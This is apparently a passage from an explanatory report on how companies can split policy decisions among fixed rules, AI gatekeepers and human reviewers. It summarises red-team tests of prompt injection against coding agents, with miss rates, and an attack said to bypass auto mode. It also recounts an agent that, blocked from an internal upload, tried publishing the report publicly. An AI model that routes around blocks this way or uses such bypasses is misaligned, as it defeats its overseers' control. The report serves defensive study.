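Suppose any purchase above $5,000 needs a manager's approval, and an employee buys $12,000 of furniture in three orders of $4,000. A fixed rule or a language model that checks each order separately will approve all three. To catch this, the company has to add up related orders, such as those from one employee to one supplier within a month.

Detecting a pattern across requests requires a record of earlier ones. Sending each case to a model separately keeps earlier cases from affecting later rulings, but it also hides the pattern. The company can avoid this conflict by having ordinary software calculate the total across requests and pass only that number to the model.

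Many sequences of actions have no total to calculate. An agent might copy customer records into a project folder on Monday and publish the folder on Friday. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), an account by the AI safety company Apollo Research of testing Anthropic's check, describes how hard it is to decide when to step in. Blocking the copying will also stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting for the publishing leaves fewer chances to prevent the damage.

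### Missing facts

An employee asks an AI assistant to put a customer list in a shared folder, which the policy allows if the folder is internal. The gatekeeper receives the folder's name but no record that a colleague made the folder public last month. A more capable model wouldn't help, as the calculation behind PolicyGuard showed. Software has to check whether the folder is public and pass the result to the gatekeeper. Auto mode now does something similar for code, checking whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything there.

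A fact can also be out of date. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that handles customer support tickets checks its permissions when it starts and reuses the result. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the old permission still gives access to customers' accounts. The remedy is to check permissions again at every request.

Giving an AI gatekeeper more context isn't always safer, though. Apollo Research warns that it costs money, slows the check and creates more openings for prompt injection. An attacker has almost no room to hide an instruction in a lookup that can return only "public" or "private", unlike in a whole web page.

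### Routes with no check

If a company's gatekeeper reviews files attached to emails but not files uploaded to websites, an employee can send out a confidential file by uploading it, without fooling the gatekeeper. Auto mode has the same kind of gap because it exempts edits to project files from review.

AI agents can find routes around a gatekeeper without any malicious instruction, because they look for another way when their first attempt fails. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode also covered that route, so it blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions.

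The agencies recommend controls at every point where information enters or leaves a system. Putting the check next to whatever needs protection can be simpler. For example, if the payment system rejects every transfer that lacks a recorded approval, the route the request took matters much less.

This works only if few people and programs can create an approval. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the agent's access and can approve payments, which appear in the logs as a trusted agent's usual work.

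A gatekeeper can also be bypassed if a check breaks down and the system continues without it. The agencies therefore want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the system it protects. Apollo then tested it again, including with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

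The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because a developer can fix the attacks it has been shown and remain vulnerable to others. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Anthropic doesn't publish separate miss rates for the unseen attacks. If auto mode had missed 12% of them at first, it would now miss about 8% (half of the 12% plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks.

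Anthropic also doesn't report how many attacks Apollo used, or whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic measured the earlier 17% in March on real cases of overreach, so the drop to 7% doesn't show that auto mode improved by that much.

### No successes in 720 attempts

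Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex has a mode called Auto-review, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which the agent came across planted instructions to do something irreversible, such as leaking data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

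| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zeros are weaker evidence for auto mode than they look, because the Claude models hardly ever failed without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. OpenAI's check had far more successes to prevent and reduced them from 137 to 42, or by about 70%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still more vulnerable with the check than the Claude models were without one.

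Better evidence for auto mode comes from a browser test in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a report published with the model in July 2026. Professional attackers prepared 129 scenarios, and Anthropic ran each one ten times. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With auto mode, they succeeded once against Opus 4.8 and never against Mythos 5. The test doesn't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the program that scans incoming text.

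The 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test are not independent. All ten attempts at a scenario share the same task and planted text, so a model that resists once will probably resist again. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 attempts and would rule out only rates above about 4%. The true limit is somewhere in between, and it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

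Repetition also makes the Codex result harder to interpret, because its 42 successes could come from 42 scenarios that each failed once or from five that failed nearly every time. The Opus 5 system card shows how concentrated failures can be. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in 1 of the 14 scenarios.

The attacks had also been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that isn't in the results. It's unclear which company this favoured, because attacks may transfer better to a related model, but Anthropic could also have corrected the older model's weaknesses in its newer ones. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so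 the 5.83% may no longer apply.

None of the models was tested against attacks refined to beat its own defences, which a determined attacker would use. Later in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and issued a command to shut down the harmful program, but auto mode blocked that command. The 80% figure is Rehberger's own and covers a single attack, though one reliable attack would be enough to bypass auto mode.

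### What a lockout is worth

Someone whose request is blocked can try again. If a check misses a share m of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

At a miss rate of 7%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 77% |

A lockout after three refusals would therefore cut the chance of success from 52% to 20% for someone who would otherwise try ten times. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so its protection depends heavily on which limit applies.

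Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to treat similar requests similarly. A 7% miss rate could mean that every attack has a 7% chance of working each time, or that 7% of attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing.

Measured results fall between these extremes. The Opus 5 system card reports success rates for repeated attacks on several models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures for an older one. Both used tests from the security company Gray Swan:

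| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

A coding test in the system card shows the same pattern more clearly. Opus 4.8 faced 200 attack attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 7.03% of the attempts succeeded. In 17 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in practically every scenario.

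Attackers can also learn from a refusal, especially if the gatekeeper explains it, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. The Gray Swan test used a fixed set of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so their figures don't include this effect.

Lockouts help by limiting how many attempts an attacker can learn from. They also give the company a reason to investigate, since, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and leave failed attempts in the logs. But a lockout that counts refusals only within one session does little against someone who can start another, and even less against an instruction planted on a public web page, which gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads the page.

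### The same weakness in every copy

Anthropic warns in the system card that a single text planted on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. Copies of a model are identical, so an attack that works at one company will probably work at others that use the same model in a similar way.

Human reviewers differ from one another more than copies of one model do. Suppose a forged receipt would fool one clerk in five, and a fraudster sends it to 1,000 clerks. About 200 will pay, and some of the other 800 will probably report the forgery. Now suppose 1,000 companies use copies of one model, and there is a one-in-five chance that the forgery fools that model. The expected number of payments is still 200, but the actual number will probably be close to zero or 1,000. If nearly every copy accepts the receipt, there may be no refusals to alert anyone.

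People share weaknesses too, as the calls to the tax agency's employees showed. Correcting one means retraining every employee, and some will still make the mistake. A developer can correct a model's weakness once and send the fix to every customer.

Attacks can transfer between models from two developers, which limits the benefit of using both. The attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimised against a Claude model succeeded in about a fifth of attempts against OpenAI's model when it had no check. Two checks may be less likely to fail together if they examine different things, as auto mode's scanner and classifier do. Anthropic says the two fail independently, but its browser test measured only their combined effect.

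## How should decisions be divided among fixed rules, AI and people?

A weakness shared by every copy of a model does less damage if the model can't approve anything important by itself. A company can arrange this by splitting its policy into separate decisions and assigning each one to a fixed rule, a model, a person or a combination. The choice depends mostly on whether someone can state the decision's condition exactly, how much harm an error would do and how easily it could be reversed, whether anyone gains from deception, and how common legitimate exceptions are.

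A fixed rule should decide when the condition is exact and software can look up the facts. It costs almost nothing to run, and flattery doesn't affect it. For example, the condition "no cheaper room was available" is exact, but software can check it only with access to that night's hotel bookings.

The cost of an error determines how much checking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the AI's approval is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the share of wrong approvals that a reviewer catches, and r the cost of a review. Reviewing approvals pays for itself when

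p × c × L > r

Suppose a review costs $4 and 1% of approvals are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones is worth paying if each wrong approval loses more than $800. If the reviewer catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands that auto mode missed, the loss has to exceed $8,000. When a mistake is reversible, the loss is only the cost of undoing it. A company can recover $60 from an employee's next claim, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

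If someone gains by deceiving the check, the decision should depend on records that person can't write, such as the airline's record of the cancellation. If legitimate exceptions are common, a fixed rule shouldn't make both final approvals and final refusals. For example, it can approve every hotel bill under the cap and send the rest for review instead of refusing them.

Applied to a company's finance office, this gives:

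| Decision | Features that matter most | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a $150 hotel bill | Exact condition, small loss | A fixed rule |
| Pay a $260 hotel bill | Exact cap, common exceptions, small loss | Software looks up the flight, then a model decides |
| Pay for a "reasonable" client dinner | Inexact condition, small loss | A model, with staff auditing a sample |
| Pay an invoice to a new bank account | Large loss, hard to reverse, strong motive to deceive | A fixed rule holds the payment until a person has phoned the supplier |
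| Open the payroll files | Exact condition, leaks are permanent | A fixed rule, using recorded access rights |
| Dismiss an employee over false claims | Inexact condition, severe harm if wrong | A person, with AI limited to gathering evidence |

This method applies the evidence on errors and manipulation, but it has not been tested. Two companies could reasonably differ on whether a fixed rule, an AI or a person should decide about the client dinner.

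### Access rights and hard limits

A company could give a model every document it owns and instruct it to summarise only those the user may see. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that this confuses guidance with enforcement. The instruction tells the model what the company wants, but the model still reads the forbidden documents, so a mistake or a hidden instruction can lead it to reveal them.

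The post recommends deciding what a user may access before involving the model. One program applies fixed rules to determine what the user may see, and another blocks everything else. The application then retrieves the permitted documents and builds the model's prompt from them. An employee who isn't allowed to see colleagues' salaries can't persuade the model to reveal them, because the model never received the salary file.

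A language model's verdict depends on text that other people write, while a user's access rights are in a record that few people can change. This is a stronger objection than the post's point that language models aren't deterministic, because people could still persuade a model that always gave the same answer to the same input.

Hard limits should be enforced outside the model for the same reason. The AI shopkeeper in Project Vend could not have sold goods at a loss if the payment software had rejected any price below cost. Someone still has to check that the limit is right, because Robodebt's software consistently applied a rule that was wrong.

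### A minimum that the model can't go below

Sometimes a company wants a model's judgment but also needs to guarantee a minimum level of caution. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) tested a way to combine the two in employee onboarding, the work of giving new staff accounts, software and access to data. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic profiles of new employees that it considered realistic. The system had to assign each profile to standard scrutiny, enhanced scrutiny or human approval. The company's policy required human approval for managers and contractors with high data access, which applied to 43 of the profiles.

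The researchers had two small models choose the level, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the guarded version, software also calculated the policy's minimum from the fields in the profile and used whichever level was stricter:

final level = max(model's level, policy's minimum)

If a model gave an invalid answer, the software applied the policy directly. The results were:

| | Sensitive profiles sent for approval (of 43) | Other profiles sent needlessly (of 123) |
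|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 put all 43 sensitive profiles in the "enhanced" category, which indicates elevated risk but is one level too low. Its overall accuracy was still about 74%, because most profiles needed no approval.

However, the researchers left the policy out of both models' instructions, so Qwen2.5 didn't disobey a rule. Both models had to guess how cautious the company wanted to be. A larger model that had read the policy might have done much better. The perfect results with the minimum are also unsurprising, because the minimum and the correct answers came from the same policy. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rule without any model would have scored 100% on this decision. They would keep the model for choices that the policy leaves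 open, such as which set of software permissions suits a new employee's role.

Even in the guarded version, the software determined most of the levels. In one run, it raised Qwen2.5's level for 143 of the 166 profiles, 43 of them to human approval and 100 from standard to enhanced. It never lowers a level, so it can't prevent needless escalations like Llama's. The drop from 10 to 8 must therefore be variation between runs. The guarantee also assumes that the profile is correct. If somebody records a contractor as a permanent employee, the software may calculate too low a minimum.

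### Denying by default

New employees' profiles have fixed fields, but people usually request data in a sentence or two, which has to be interpreted. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for such requests, built with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model reads the request, the company's policies and descriptions of the data, but not the data itself. It works out who is asking and why, how sensitive the data is, and which regulations apply.

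The controller then applies ten non-negotiable rules before it weighs any risks. It denies a request that states no purpose, for example, or one that would share data with an outside company without an agreement. It also denies a request by default if it can't identify the requester, finds no relevant policy or gets no answer from the model. A request that passes these checks can still be denied, or it can be approved, sometimes with conditions such as replacing personal details with codes.

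The model alone decided 10 of 14 synthetic cases correctly, and the model with the rules decided 13 correctly. In the three corrected cases, the model alone had offered conditional access where the policy required a denial. One was a vague request for a broad set of customer data, one was a request for profit margins from someone without clearance, and one was a request that would have shared data externally without an agreement. The remaining error was approving a request outright instead of with conditions.

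Fourteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The 95% confidence interval for the full system is 69% to 99%. Al Mandalawi and colleagues report that false approvals fell from three in five to zero. But their formula counts only outright approvals, and by that formula the rate was already zero before the rules were added. They conclude that the controller beats its baselines, but they give no results for human reviewers or a conventional rule engine.

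The controller's rules depend more on the model than the onboarding minimum does, because they act on the model's interpretation of the request. The rule about missing purposes fails if the model doesn't notice that the purpose is missing or if the employee invents one. A company could make other rules more secure by having software look up the employee's clearance or the signed agreement.

When a system denies by default, every missing record or outage causes a false alarm. That may be acceptable when the policy protects profit margins, but not in a hospital, where the hard-to-override warfarin alert delayed treatment for four patients. The controller makes some allowance for emergencies. When someone needed patient data for an urgent repair, it granted access with a time limit, logging and an approval requirement.

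### When human review is nominal

Human review adds protection when the reviewer has or can get information the model lacks, has time to check, and has the authority to overturn the verdict. A programmer knows which branches he wanted to delete, and a finance officer can phone a supplier about a change of bank account. A reviewer who sees only the model's verdict and the text it was based on has much less to add.

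That reviewer may also defer to the model. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
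|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Mammograms are hard to classify, so a clerk checking a hotel bill against a cap would probably be better at resisting a wrong verdict. A clerk deciding whether a bill is "reasonable" has no exact test and may be more easily misled, as the radiologists were.

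IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". He points out that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always tell how a model reached its result.

A company can reduce the problem by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the model's, at least on a sample of cases. It can also ask them for a specific fact, such as the name of the person who confirmed the new bank account, instead of a click on "approve". Pacella and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer when a fixed rule has overruled the model, so that the reviewer gives less weight to the model's confident explanation. Reviewers have time for these steps only if the system doesn't send them too many cases.

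### How many cases can reviewers handle?

Suppose a gatekeeper makes 10,000 decisions a day, 20 of them on real violations, and sends everything it flags to a person. Suppose also that it misses 17% of violations, as auto mode did in March. The table compares auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% with the 8.1% rate at which Llama 3.1 sent ordinary onboarding profiles for approval. The rates come from very different tasks, so the comparison shows only how much the false-alarm rate matters.

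| | False-alarm rate of 0.4% | False-alarm rate of 8.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations escalated | 17 | 17 |
| Permitted cases escalated | 40 | 808 |
| Total for review | 57 | 825 |
| Work at three minutes a case | 3 hours | 41 hours |
| Reviewers needed at six hours a day | 1, for half the day | 7 |
| Share of escalated cases that are violations | 29% | 2% |

If the company has one reviewer and the higher rate, each case gets 26 seconds. The reviewer would see about 49 harmless cases for every violation. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of targets that were this rare. If the reviewer missed the same share, about five of the 17 escalated violations would get through, in addition to the three the gatekeeper never flagged.

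The company could hire six more people, but escalating fewer cases is usually cheaper. It can send a person only the cases where an error would be expensive, and return the others to the applicant with a request for the missing receipt or approval. It can also write an exact exception to the rule for a frequent cause of false alarms. Raising the escalation threshold for every kind of case would also reduce the load, but it would let more violations through.

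### Keeping a gatekeeper accurate

A gatekeeper's error rates can change when the company rewords the policy, the developer updates the model or applicants learn what gets approved. The company can't tell from ordinary records whether the miss rate has risen, because a missed violation looks the same as a correct approval.

Random audits of approvals are a poor way to find rare violations. In the example with the lower false-alarm rate, about 3 of the 9,943 cases that the gatekeeper approves each day are violations. An auditor who checks 200 of them at random has about a 7% chance of finding any. Auditors find more violations when they choose approvals with large amounts, new suppliers or several related claims, but the results then no longer give an overall error rate.

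Staff can measure the miss rate directly by submitting invented cases that they know break the policy, with safeguards to stop any payment or action from going through. If the gatekeeper misses 17 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 11% to 26%. Staff should also submit permitted cases that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. They should repeat the test after every change of model, instructions or policy, and write new cases regularly so that nobody tunes the system to the old ones. They can also plant cases among the escalations to check whether the human reviewers are still reading them.

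Refusals need audits too, because some employees won't complain when they are wrongly refused. An auditor who judges a sample of refused requests without seeing the gatekeeper's verdict can find wrong refusals that nobody reported.

The log should record enough to explain each decision. Pacella and colleagues' system records the model's proposal, any change the fixed rule made, any fallback and the final level. A log like this would have shown within days that Qwen2.5 always chose a level below human approval. When a person overrides a verdict, the log should also include the reason.

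The company can then use overrides to improve the policy. If 30 of the 40 overrides in a quarter concerned cancelled flights, it could raise the cap to $350 whenever the airline's records confirm a cancellation, so that a fixed rule could handle most of these claims. But somebody should first check that the overrides were right. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but were usually right only about the allergy alerts, so frequent overrides alone don't show that a rule should be relaxed.

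People should also be able to appeal to a person who can change the decision and who sees the facts the gatekeeper used and the reason it gave. Sending the appeal back to the same model would give a dishonest applicant another attempt and weaken any lockout after repeated blocks. After a successful appeal, the company should look for similar cases. The Australian government didn't do this when a tribunal member rejected Robodebt's calculations. Appeals reveal only false alarms, because people don't appeal when they receive a payment they weren't entitled to.

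### What the law requires

EU law requires human involvement in some decisions, however accurate the AI is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Refusing someone $60 would rarely be significant enough, but refusing them a loan or dismissing them from a job probably would be.

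A decision can still fall under Article 22 if a person is added at the end. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission proposed new wording for the article in November 2025, so the text may have changed since.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment and credit assessment, but an expense check would probably count only if the company used it to evaluate or discipline staff. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it.

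This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). It will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. It will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body.

Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness or regulate the risk itself, since a system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias. Their doubt fits Mackworth's finding that urging people to be especially attentive did not improve their performance. A reviewer with 26 seconds per case can lack the time to disagree with the system, even if they understand automation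 bias.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice that names a human contact or provides another way to reach one, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

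The act excludes identity and access management tools, so it generally doesn't cover ordinary software that controls who can open a file. It also doesn't cover a gatekeeper that only refuses an expense claim, but its requirements could apply if the company later dismisses the employee because the gatekeeper flagged her claims as false. It's unclear how much the company would then have to do, because the act doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes.

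The act lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The choice could determine whether the reviewer catches an error. If an attendance log wrongly shows that an employee missed three shifts, a reviewer who checks the AI's conclusion against the same log will confirm the mistake, while one who asks the employee's supervisor may learn that she was at work.
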